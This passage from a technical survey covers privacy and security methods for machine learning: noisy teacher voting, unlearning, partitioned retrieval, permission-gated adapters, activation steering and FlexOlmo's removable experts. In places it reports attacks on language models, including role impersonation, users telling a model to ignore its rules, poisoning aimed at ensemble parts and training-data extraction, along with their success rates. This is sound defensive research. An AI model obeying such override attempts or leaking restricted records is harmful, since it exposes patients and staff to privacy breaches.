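The operator could use trust levels to strengthen this defence by putting every source that anyone can join into the same eight of the 50 parts. An attacker could then never overturn a 34-to-16 vote through these sources, however many accounts they opened. But the other 42 models would learn nothing from the open sources, and the protection would fail if the operator put a malicious source among the trusted ones. Papernot similarly suggested that training models on independent data pipelines could reduce exposure to poisoning.

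### Adding noise to the votes

A vote among separately trained models can also keep training data confidential. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) splits private records among models called teachers. If nearly all the teachers agree on a label, the result of the vote hardly depends on any single record.

A plain vote can still leak information. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) pointed out that when two labels are within one vote of each other, a single teacher can decide the result. Someone who sees the answer change could then learn something about that teacher's data. PATE therefore adds random noise to the count for each label before picking the winner. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, used noise from a normal distribution, so the answer is

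argmaxⱼ { nⱼ + N(0, σ²) },

where nⱼ is the number of votes for label j and σ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose there are 250 teachers and σ is 40. If the teachers vote 126 to 124, the leading label wins about 51 per cent of the time. If one teacher in the majority changes its vote, this falls to 50 per cent, so an observer learns almost nothing about that teacher's vote. If the teachers vote 200 to 50, the leading label still wins more than 99 per cent of the time, so the noise mostly affects answers on which the teachers were closely divided.

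The resulting guarantee is a slightly looser form of differential privacy. One record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, as before, plus an extra amount, δ. This extra amount is roughly the probability that the stricter guarantee fails, and developers keep it very small, for example at 0.00001.

Each answer from the teachers can reveal something about the private data, and these losses of privacy add up. The developer therefore keeps the teachers private and has them label a limited number of public examples. A new model, the student, learns from these labels, and users can query it without any further loss of privacy. This requires public data that resemble the private data, and a hospital may not have any.

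Papernot and colleagues reduced privacy loss by skipping examples on which the teachers disagreed. Answering those examples loses the most privacy, and the answers are also the most likely to be wrong. With this change, they reported good accuracy at ε below 1 on a character-recognition task with 150 classes and some wrongly labelled training data. A wide gap between the votes for the top two labels therefore reduces the privacy lost by an answer and makes the answer harder to poison.

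### Different privacy budgets for different people

ε is often called a privacy budget. If everyone has the same budget, it has to be low enough for the most cautious contributor, and the extra noise reduces accuracy for all users. Abadi and colleagues had raised the possibility of weighting records differently. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways of doing this in PATE. Under its definition, each person has their own ε, which limits how much the output probabilities can change when only that person's record is added or removed.

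One method, weighting, puts people with the same privacy budget in the same parts and gives more weight to the votes of teachers trained on less cautious people's records. Doubling a teacher's weight roughly quadruples the privacy loss for the people in its part. The other method, upsampling, gives copies of the less cautious people's records to several teachers.

Mühl and colleagues tested weighting on MNIST and on US census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Half the records always had a budget of 0.69. The teachers labelled examples until somebody's budget ran out.

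| Budget of the other half (ε) | MNIST labels | MNIST student accuracy | Census labels | Census student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (same for everyone) | 257 | 88.7% | 88 | 79.9% |
| 1.39 | 492 | 93.1% | 203 | 81.8% |
| 2.08 | 890 | 94.7% | 349 | 82.6% |
| 2.77 | 1,239 | 96.3% | 530 | 82.8% |

The gain on MNIST is large. On the census data it is only about three percentage points, but always guessing the lower income would already be right about 75 per cent of the time. Upsampling was less reliable. In three of the nine budget combinations tabulated for MNIST, it produced fewer labels than giving everyone the strictest budget.

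Individual budgets can also change which groups the model works well for. With a uniform budget of 0.69, the student's accuracy was 25 per cent on high earners and 98 per cent on low earners. When Mühl and colleagues raised only the high earners' budget, to 2.77, accuracy rose to 84 per cent on high earners and fell to 74 per cent on low earners. If patients with a stigmatised disease ask for more privacy than others, a hospital's model could become worse at recognising that disease. Mühl and colleagues did not try weighting in this experiment because most teachers would have seen only one income group, a problem that can also arise when the training data is split by source.

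Individual privacy budgets don't require a vote. In *Have it your way*, Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023) added them to the usual method of private training, which caps each record's correction to the weights and adds noise. They either used records from less cautious people more often or gave those records a higher cap, so that the records stood out more from the noise. They reported better accuracy than with a uniform budget on several image and language datasets.

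Few people could choose a sensible value of ε. Mühl and colleagues suggest letting people choose between high, average and low privacy, while a regulator or ethics committee sets the value of ε for each level. Boenisch and colleagues add that the choices should stay secret, because a request for strong privacy may reveal something about a person. These budgets apply to the people who supply data, not to those who use the model.

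### When a source withdraws

Splitting the data also reduces the computation needed to remove a source later. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to handle requests from people who use their legal right to have their data erased (*Machine Unlearning*, 2019). The operator retrains only the model whose part of the data contained the person's records. During training, the operator adds each part slice by slice and saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last version that had not seen the withdrawn data. The saved weights take up extra storage.

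Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 parts with 50 slices each. This made retraining 4.63 times faster for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the top five guesses. They reduced the drop in accuracy on complex tasks to about two points by starting from a model already trained on other data.

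Separate parts stop helping once there are about three times as many erasure requests as parts. Eight random requests affect about 7 of 20 parts on average, but 60 affect about 19. It therefore helps to keep records in the same part if they are likely to be withdrawn together. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this for a company operating in several countries whose users request erasure at different rates. This would also suit a source the operator doubts, since its records would be in one part instead of all 20.

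Differential privacy limits a record's influence but doesn't remove it, so it doesn't eliminate the need for retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues noted that SISA is stricter than a defence against poisoning needs to be. Such a defence only has to undo the damage from an attack, whereas a person who withdraws their data is entitled to a model that could have been trained without it.

### Language models and retrieved passages

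These methods are much harder to apply to the training of a large language model. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies SISA to image networks rather than language models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the training text for one model of 13 billion parameters, split 50 ways, would be enough for models of only 260 million parameters each. To guarantee that it tolerates 250 poisoned documents, Deep Partition Aggregation would need about 500 models, even if they always agreed, and each would have about 26 million parameters.

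The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that a single document can corrupt a model. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were not enough. If this also holds for the smaller models in a vote, an attacker could scatter 5,000 documents evenly over 50 parts without corrupting any. An attacker who knows the hash function could do better by aiming the documents at just over half the parts.

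An operator could also train one base model on trusted text and split only the less trusted fine-tuning data. This would resemble sharing the photographs and splitting the labels, and it would avoid training every model from scratch. Independently trained experts, which are sub-networks within a larger model, can reduce the duplication further.

Splitting the documents that a language model retrieves is easier than splitting training data, because it requires no retraining. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. If the system retrieves ten passages and puts them in groups of two, two corrupted passages can affect at most two of the five answers.

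Combining the answers is difficult because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. If asked for the highest mountain, a model might reply "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" or "Everest is the highest", and a simple count would treat these as three separate answers. Counting shared words would match the two replies that mention Everest but miss Sagarmatha, the mountain's Nepali name. RobustRAG therefore needs special methods of combining text.

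The isolation also requires an extra run of the model for every group, and it can separate passages that belong together. When the nurse asks about a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys, one passage may contain the usual dose and another the adjustment for kidney disease. If those passages are in different groups, most of the answers may leave out the adjustment, and the vote could produce the wrong dose even without an attack. Grouping passages by author would keep some related passages together and stop an attacker with many documents from reaching every group, but the hospital would have to know who wrote each passage.

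## One adapter for each security domain: Permissioned LLMs

A vote among models gives everyone the same answer, which is a problem when users are allowed to read different files. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on all its files, including patient charts, payroll records and board minutes. A porter who asks about a surgeon's salary may then get the right figure, even though the file system does not let porters open the payroll folder. Fine-tuning does not carry the files' permissions over to the weights.

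The hospital could train only on files that all staff may read, but this would leave out many useful ones. It could also state in each prompt who is asking and what they may know, but users can often get around such instructions with cleverly worded requests. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) instead sort an organisation's records into security domains, each a set of records that require the same credentials to read. They train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each domain. When someone asks a question, the system switches on only the adapters for domains that this person may read.

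### How a low-rank adapter works

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the entries of those matrices directly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, next to it. The layer's output is then

h = W₀x + BAx,

where x is the layer's input. A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers into a correction to the output. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. With r set to 64, as in the experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues, A and B have about 524,000 entries between them, or 3 per cent as many.

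The system switches the adapter off by leaving out BAx, which restores the model to exactly what it was before fine-tuning. This works because all the adapters start from the same frozen weights and each trains only on its own domain. Subtracting a record's contribution from ordinary weights does not restore the earlier model.

### Activate, Merge and Union

In the simplest design, Activate, each domain has one adapter. Every training batch comes from a single domain and changes only that domain's adapter. If a user may read several domains, the system activates the adapters for those domains and averages their outputs. Jayaraman and colleagues found that performance collapsed with more than two domains because the adapters interfered with each other. For example, if the finance adapter raises a number inside the model by 4 and the legal adapter lowers it by 4, averaging cancels both changes.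 Dilution may also cause some of the loss, since averaging five adapters leaves each with a fifth of its usual effect.

Merge combines the trained adapters in advance, so the operator has to know which combinations of domains users may read and build one merged adapter for each. Jayaraman and colleagues tried several merging algorithms and chose one based on singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix down into its main directions. Merge did slightly worse than Activate for two domains on most datasets and better for three or more, but it too got worse as the number of domains grew.

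Union trains a new adapter for each combination of domains, using their pooled records. It gave the best results and still performed well with more than four domains, but it takes far more training. With n domains there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, and each domain belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them.

| Domains | Possible combinations | Combinations that use each domain's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
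| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 512 |

If five domains are the same size, training an adapter for each of the 31 possible combinations takes 16 times as much computation as training one per domain. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations, which seems likely because few jobs require both payroll records and psychiatric notes. Upkeep is harder to avoid. If a patient withdraws a record, the hospital has to retrain every adapter that used that record's domain, which could be 16 of the 31. A new employee with an unusual combination of permissions has to wait for a new adapter to be trained, or use a merged one in the meantime.

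### What the proof guarantees

Jayaraman and colleagues call a response relevant to a user's domains if the model produced it with the weights that those domains affected, plus any weights that belong to no domain. Access control is correct if every response is relevant to the domains of the user who receives it. They prove that their system meets this definition by noting that only a domain's own records change its adapter, and that a merged or union adapter depends only on the domains it combines. The system uses only adapters that match the user's permissions, so records from other domains cannot have affected the weights that produced the response.

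The proof assumes that the authentication system correctly works out and maintains the set of domains each user may read, and that neither users nor attackers can see or change that set.

The guarantee also covers only the source of a response, not its content. If someone saves a payroll spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, the system trains the general staff adapter on it and the proof still holds. Any secret in the base model's pretraining data is also available to everyone. The operator therefore has to get the domain labels right before training, and correcting one afterwards means retraining an adapter.

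### Two ways to audit the separation

A proof about the design doesn't rule out mistakes in the program that implements it. An auditor can test the program by asking the same question twice, once as a user with access to the relevant domains, Sᵤ, and once as a user with access only to other domains, Sᵥ. The answers should be better in the first case. Jayaraman and colleagues call the average difference the access advantage, and require that

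E[ relv(f(q), Sᵤ) ⊖ relv(f(q), Sᵥ) ] ≥ α,

where q is a question about the data in Sᵤ, f(q) is the model's response, relv is a score between 0 and 1 for how much the response reveals about the domains in question, ⊖ is a suitable measure of difference, and α is a threshold that the auditor chooses. The two sets of domains must not overlap, because shared domains would shrink the difference even if the system worked correctly.

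This measure has two versions. One, the Utility Gap Index, compares the quality of the answers. If the history adapter correctly answers 55 per cent of a set of history questions and the sports adapter 5 per cent, the gap is 0.50. The index averages these gaps over all pairs of domains.

The Domain Distinguishability Index uses membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training set. The auditor switches on one domain's adapter and gives records from that domain and from another a membership score, based for example on how well the model predicts their text. The index is usually the probability that a random record from the adapter's training data scores higher than a random record from the other domain. A value of 1 means the scores separate the two domains perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

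### What the experiments found

Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five public datasets. The domains were subjects, such as biology and chemistry, rather than real company folders. For comparison, they also trained a shared adapter on all the domains, both with and without a label in each prompt, such as "use domain 1". The table gives results for Llama when the user may read one domain. Accuracy is the share of unseen questions for which the model's answer matched the correct one word for word, and the index uses a membership test called Min-K%++.

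| Dataset | Domains | Training records | Accuracy, shared adapter | Accuracy, separate adapters | Distinguishability, separate adapters | Distinguishability, prompt labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 3 | 2,936 | 60% | 49% | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3 | 360 | 5% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 10 | 4,089 | 17% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
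| RCV1 (news articles) | 4 | 45,622 | 17% | 18% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| PubMedQA (medical articles) | 10 | 200,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The prompt labels had almost no effect. They differed by only one or two tokens, and the model tended to ignore them. Separate adapters were easy to tell apart, and on the larger datasets they reduced accuracy little or not at all. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 17 to 2 per cent, probably because each adapter was trained on only about a tenth of an already small dataset. Voting ensembles lose accuracy for the same reason. Jayaraman and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

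The utility gap on SimpleQA reached about 0.50. This gap must come mostly from questions the adapters had been trained on, since they answered only 2 per cent of new questions correctly. On PubMedQA, the gap was close to zero. A clustering algorithm had divided the articles into domains, and an adapter trained on one cluster answered another cluster's questions about as well as that cluster's own adapter did. In such a case, access control can still protect individual records, but it cannot keep general medical knowledge within one domain.

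The differences between the three designs appear once a user may read two domains. These are the utility gaps in word-for-word accuracy for Llama.

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Jayaraman and colleagues suggested that a gap above 0.2 is enough to conclude that access control works. Activate and Merge would fail that test on GPQA and RCV1, although neither used any weights from a forbidden domain. The gap is small because the combined adapters answered badly, so an auditor who sees a low value cannot tell a leak from a poor model. Jayaraman and colleagues consider distinguishability the better audit measure because poor answers affect it less. On RCV1 it was 0.80 for Activate, 0.84 for Merge and 0.99 for Union.

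The index can stay high despite a small leak. Suppose a mistake adds 5 per cent of the payroll records to the staff adapter's training data, and the test otherwise separates the two domains perfectly. The leaked records score as high as the adapter's own, so the test does no better than chance on them, but the index falls only from 1 to 0.975. An auditor who cares about individual records should check the highest-scoring records from the forbidden domain as well as the average.

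The result for a single pair of domains can also be misleading. With prompt labels on SimpleQA, distinguishability averaged 0.50, but the standard deviation between pairs was 0.43, so many pairs were close to 0 or 1. Some subjects were presumably easier for the model to predict than others, regardless of the label in the prompt. These differences cancel out when the auditor tests each pair in both directions and averages the results.

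### The opposite reading in PermDoRA

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) used the same index in *PermDoRA* and treated a high value as a weakness. They gave all domains a shared adapter and each domain a smaller correction. In an audit of three SimpleQA subjects, distinguishability averaged 0.65. They concluded that separate adapters do not guarantee privacy, because the model's behaviour still gave some indication of which records it had trained on.

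Jayaraman and colleagues would consider 0.65 a poor result, far below their 0.98 on the same dataset, whereas Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues would consider 0.98 much worse. The lower value probably reflects weaker memorisation, since Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues used thinner adapters and a lower learning rate, and penalised large changes to the weights.

Both readings make sense, but they concern different people. Suppose a physician may read all the cancer clinic's records. It does no harm if she can tell from the cancer adapter's answers that a record was in its training data, because she could open the record anyway. An auditor can use the same signal to confirm that the right adapter is on. But if the hospital also lets visiting researchers query the cancer adapter without letting them read the records, those who can recognise training records can find out who was a patient at the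 clinic.

Neither reading directly measures whether data leak to someone who has access only to another adapter. To test this, an auditor could switch on the payroll adapter and compare cancer records the hospital used for training with similar ones it held back. In this test, a value near 0.5 would be the good result.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues mainly investigated why adapters interfere when an operator combines them. To test the hypothesis that the adapters' corrections point in overlapping directions, they separated each correction into a direction and a size, averaged the directions on a sphere, and compared this with ordinary averaging. On SimpleQA with Llama, both methods answered about 0.5 per cent of questions correctly, whether two or three domains were combined. The amount of overlap between corrections was a poor predictor of how well the combination worked. Sivaramakrishnan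 and colleagues suspect that the interference arises later, when the corrections pass through the model's nonlinear layers together.

In the audit, a single domain's adapter raised accuracy from 0.7 to 12.4 per cent, so combining adapters may have erased nearly everything they had learned. This comparison is uncertain, because the main single-domain test showed a gain of only about 1 percentage point on the same dataset. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also defined the utility gap as the gain over a model without the domain's adapter, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Jayaraman and colleagues.

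### One network that follows permissions

Other researchers keep one network and try to make it enforce permissions. SudoLM trains a model to release restricted knowledge only if the prompt contains a secret key. sudoLLM instead adds subtle signals about the user to the wording of each query, and trains the model to use them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that such training works for a simple choice between answering and refusing, but has trouble with many roles and levels.

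Two newer methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt, and leave its weights alone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, noticed that the same question produces different activations when the prompt states a different role. Their method, AAAC, averages the activations for each role over a set of labelled examples and uses the result as an anchor. When a user asks a question, the system measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's role. It lets the model answer normally if the distance is small and refuses if it is large. In between, it adds

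v = α(cₚ − h) − β Σⱼ(cⱼ − h)

to the activations h, where cₚ is the anchor for the user's role and the cⱼ are the anchors for roles the user does not have. This moves the activations towards the permitted role and away from the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on 11,000 invented business questions about five departments. They attacked three models with prompts in which the user pretended to have another role. These attacks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time against models with no access rules, 28 to 31 per cent when the rules were in the prompt, and 8 to 10 per cent with AAAC. AAAC made responses 10 to 25 per cent slower. On one model, Gemma-7B, it also satisfied only 75 per cent of permitted requests, compared with 81 per cent when the rules were in the prompt.

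PERMIT deals with restricted information that is already in the prompt. For example, a receptionist and a physician may ask about the same medical record, but the receptionist should learn only the patient's contact details. Separate adapters do not help because the whole record has already reached the model. Sun and colleagues found that stating a permission in the prompt changed the activations mainly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation. PERMIT learns such a set of directions and adjusts the activations only along them, differently for each permission level.

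They compared it with ControlNet, an earlier method of steering activations, on questions about hospital documents with four levels of permission. The F1 score measures how accurately and completely the answers gave the permitted information.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, answers that leak | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, answers that leak | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
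| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

PERMIT leaked the least and kept most of the useful information. It added a few hundredths of a second per answer on Llama and about 0.3 seconds on Qwen. When users claimed to be administrators or told the Llama model to ignore its rules, 1.0 per cent of its answers leaked restricted information, compared with 14.0 per cent when the rules were in the prompt. Sun and colleagues do not offer a formal guarantee, and recommend adding PERMIT to existing access control. If the restricted information is in separate fields of a record, it would be safer for the hospital to remove those fields before the record reaches the model.

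### Keys in the prompt: LOCKET

Shaaban and Elmahallawy's *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, a system that trains one adapter on an organisation's original text and another on a copy in which software has masked names, addresses and other personal details. Authorised requests begin with a secret token, which a small neural network called a router uses to select the adapter that can reveal personal data. All other requests go to the adapter trained on the masked text.

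A user without the key cannot change the router's choice of adapter by adding text to the prompt. The router reads the model's activations at the position of the key, right after the marker that opens the prompt. In these models, the activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so text after the key cannot affect the activations the router reads. Shaaban and Elmahallawy reported that the router always picked the right adapter in their tests and added less than 4 per cent to the response time. If someone steals a key, the organisation can replace it and retrain the router without retraining the adapters.

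LOCKET gives unauthorised users more than Activate does, because they can still benefit from what the model learned from the masked records. But it depends on the masking software, which may miss a nickname or a rare disease that identifies a patient. Shaaban and Elmahallawy say that leakage falls substantially without a key, but they don't claim that it stops. The router also seems unnecessary for a service that already authenticates its users. An ordinary table of permissions could pick the adapter, as in Permissioned LLMs, instead of a neural network that might make a mistake.

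### Whether knowledge is too entangled to divide

Zhang and colleagues justified steering activations by arguing that nobody can cleanly divide a model's weights by permission. In their view, restricted knowledge is spread throughout the network and mixed with general abilities, so cutting it out would damage the model. They compared AAAC only with prompt-based methods, so they did not test this.

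The argument is plausible for a network that has already trained on everything, because each weight then reflects many records, but it is less convincing if the operator separates the data before training. The experiments on RCV1 are a counterexample, since separate adapters were as accurate as a shared one and easy to tell apart. General abilities such as grammar stay in the frozen base model, which everyone may use, and only the new knowledge from each domain needs to go into an adapter.

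Entanglement does cause trouble when a user is allowed to read several domains. The weights of two adapters are easy to keep separate, but their effects mix when both are active, and neither merging nor averaging solved this. Union avoids the problem by training on the domains together, which is also why it needs so many adapters. Training adapters separately can also lose knowledge that depends on both domains. If one domain contains a patient's prescriptions and the other contains their kidney test results, neither adapter learns the connection between them.

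Another impossibility result covers a different situation, though it sounds relevant. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) studies feature representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from an input. For example, a phone might turn a photograph into such a list and send it to a company that needs to know only whether the person is smiling. Ideally, the company could learn nothing else from the list. The paper proves that, under realistic assumptions about the data and with any training method, no representation can be very useful for the intended task and also prevent the recipient from inferring any other attribute.

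The theorem is about hiding everything except the answer to the task, so it does not rule out hiding a particular attribute, such as age. It also concerns what a recipient can infer about an input from its representation, not what a user can learn about the training data from a model's answers, so it does not show that separate adapters must leak. It would matter if the hospital sent representations of patient records to an outside firm and relied on them to reveal only what the firm's task required.

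### Absolute and probabilistic access control

Jayaraman and colleagues reject probabilistic methods, including differential privacy, because "access control is absolute". In their view, a system either enforces it or does not. A file server that gave unauthorised users the payroll file one time in a hundred would be broken, and they hold language models to the same standard.

This is a good argument against relying on steered activations alone. AAAC let through 9.3 per cent of attacks on Llama, and Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send unlimited queries. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have a 62 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At PERMIT's rate of 1 per cent, the chance would be 63 per cent over a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

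Differential privacy offers a different kind of probabilistic guarantee. When an operator uses it in training, the guarantee covers the finished weights, so it does not weaken no matter how many questions an attacker asks. But the guarantee is much weaker for a secret that appears in many records, such as a planned merger mentioned in fifty emails. Differential privacy also cannot let the board learn about the merger while hiding it from other staff. Jayaraman and colleagues are right that it cannot replace access control.

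The guarantee for Permissioned LLMs doesn't limit what users can learn from an adapter once they have access to it. The visiting researchers who may query the cancer adapter could still try to find out who was a patient. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues therefore call for training the adapters with differential privacy where security requirements are high. The system would then use permissions to control who can query each adapter, and differential privacy to limit what they can learn about any one record.

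The absolute guarantee also depends on things that sometimes fail, such as passwords, domain labels and the program that picks the adapter. The system as a whole therefore has some probability of leaking, though this doesn't justify a weaker mechanism inside the model. Private training would limit what anyone could learn about a single record after such a failure. The noise it adds would probably reduce accuracy more here than in a shared model, because each adapter has fewer training records; the biology adapter in the GPQA experiments had only 63.

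## One expert for each data owner: FlexOlmo

Permissioned LLMs divide up data that one organisation already holds. Suppose several hospitals want a better model than any of them could train alone, but are not allowed to pool their patient records, and each may later want to withdraw its records. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model designed for this situation. Each data owner trains one part of the model on its own computers and shares only the weights. An operator combines the parts into one model and can remove any of them later.

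### Experts and routers

A standard language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token draw on earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feedforward networks side by side in each layer. These are the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The output for a token is

y = Σᵢ pᵢ Mᵢ(x), with p = softmax(r(x)) and r(x) = Wx,

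where x is the list of numbers representing the token, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the sum covers only the k experts with the highest scores. The matrix W has one row for each expert, and multiplying that row by x gives the expert's score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if there are two experts and they score 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

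Developers mostly use this design to save computation, because only a few experts run for each token. They train all the experts and the router together, so one record can affect many experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that experts trained this way tend to specialise in features such as prepositions and punctuation rather than topics. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a topic reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Deleting experts from such a model would damage it without removing the influence of any particular data source.

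### Training with a shared anchor

FlexOlmo starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, which Shi and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Training took three days on 512 high-end processors. Each owner downloads the model and copies the feedforward network in every layer, so the model has two experts. The owner then freezes the original networks and the attention layers, and trains the copies on 50 billion tokens of its own data.

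Every private expert learns to work with the same frozen expert from the public model, which makes the private experts easier to combine later, even though they are never trained together. In a test with four experts, the average score was 46.7 with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it.

The owner also trains its own row of the router, while the public expert's row stays frozen. The owner's row starts as an average of embeddings, numerical summaries that a separate model computes from 1,000 of the owner's documents, so it tends to give high scores to similar text.

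During training, a private expert competes only with the public one. A cancer clinic's row might learn to claim all medical text, since that is enough to beat the public row, and later take tokens that a heart clinic's expert would handle better. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias, bᵢ, to each private expert's score. The expert beats the public one only if

rᵢ·x + bᵢ > r_pub·x,

where rᵢ and r_pub are the two rows. With a bias of −1, a private score of 3.5 loses to a public score of 3. This encourages the row to claim only text that closely resembles the owner's data. Leaving out the bias lowered the average score from 46.7 to 45.8.

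The operator assembles the model by putting the experts side by side and stacking their rows to form the router. Nobody has to train on the combined data, and a new owner can join at any time by supplying an expert and its rows.

### Taking an expert out

If a hospital withdraws, the operator deletes the hospital's expert and router row from every layer. The hospital's records affected no other weights, so the remaining model is exactly what the operator would have assembled without that hospital. FlexOlmo needs no retraining, unlike SISA, which must retrain one of its models. Shi and colleagues say that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data. This follows from how they build the model, but they offer no formal proof.

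The guarantee covers a dataset, but the same facts may also appear in another owner's data. If a patient has been treated at two hospitals, excluding the first hospital's expert may leave much of the patient's history in the second hospital's expert.

When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of Ai2, the research institute that led the project, said owners could opt out "without any major damage at inference time" (Ai2, 2025). But news is an easy case, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. On maths, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5, so removing the maths expert would probably do much more damage.

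### Accuracy and computing costs

Shi and colleagues first combined a public web text dataset with three datasets that stood in for private data: maths, code and educational text. The table shows average scores over eight groups of tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (maths) | 42.5 |
| Best earlier method of combining models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | 46.7 |
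| FlexOlmo, with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted model, equal training compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted model, equal data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

The paper's headline claim is a 41 per cent improvement over the public model, but the average in this table rises by 30 per cent, from 36.9 to 47.8. In a larger experiment with eight datasets, it rises by 24 per cent, from 42.4 to 52.4. About two-thirds of the gain in the table comes from maths and coding, where the public model scored only 8.1 and 1.0. The average over the other six groups rises by about 5 points.

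The two unrestricted models were trained on all the datasets together. FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher than the one trained with equal compute, but this lead may be due to chance, because Shi and colleagues did not repeat the training runs and used only 100 questions per subtask. FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points lower than the one trained with more compute. That gap is a better guide to what owners lose by not pooling their data, though some of it must come from the extra compute.

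The final model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. It uses four experts for each token, which makes 20 billion parameters active, compared with 7 billion for the public model. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test stopped improving beyond four active experts, so adding owners doesn't have to increase the computation per token. But each owner's expert adds about 4 billion parameters, which normally have to stay in memory even when the expert is inactive. In a separate test with three experts, all active, FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a model trained with the same amount of compute.

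Few hospitals would have enough text to train an expert this way. A million discharge summaries of 1,000 tokens each total only 1 billion tokens, so a hospital would have to train on them 50 times to reach 50 billion. This repetition would make the expert more likely to memorise records. The hospital could train for less time, but nobody knows how well such an expert would work.

### Extracting the training data

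The hospitals never exchange records, but someone may still be able to recover records from the weights. To test this, Shi and colleagues prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset. They generated ten 256-token continuations per document and counted a document as extracted if at least one was 90 per cent similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
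|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the maths data | 0.1% |
| Maths expert, as a separate model | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the maths expert included | 0.7% |

The 0.1 per cent presumably reflects text that is easy to predict. A rate of 0.7 per cent may be acceptable for maths pages, but for 10,000 patient charts it would mean about 70 charts. The test counts only near-exact copies, so it would miss a diagnosis leaked in other words. The combined model's lower rate probably comes from mixing in the other experts. That would not protect a hospital from the operator, who has the weights of the hospital's expert and can run it alone.

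Shi and colleagues considered these rates a likely upper bound, because maths was their smallest private dataset and its expert had seen the data three times. But their own statistics show that the Reddit dataset was smaller, at 9.9 billion tokens compared with 20.3 billion for maths. A hospital that trains its expert on its records 50 times could also leak a much larger share of them. Shi and colleagues extracted 60 per cent of the documents from a model they had deliberately overfitted by training it 100 times on a small dataset.

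For private or sensitive data, FlexOlmo recommends training the expert with differential privacy, which each owner can choose to do independently. The operator can also switch on an expert only for users entitled to its data, as Permissioned LLMs does with adapters. Those adapters interfered badly with each other when a user could read more than two domains, whereas FlexOlmo improved with eight experts. The router and the shared anchor may explain the difference, but the experts were also far larger than the adapters and trained on far more data.

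### What router tuning leaves behind

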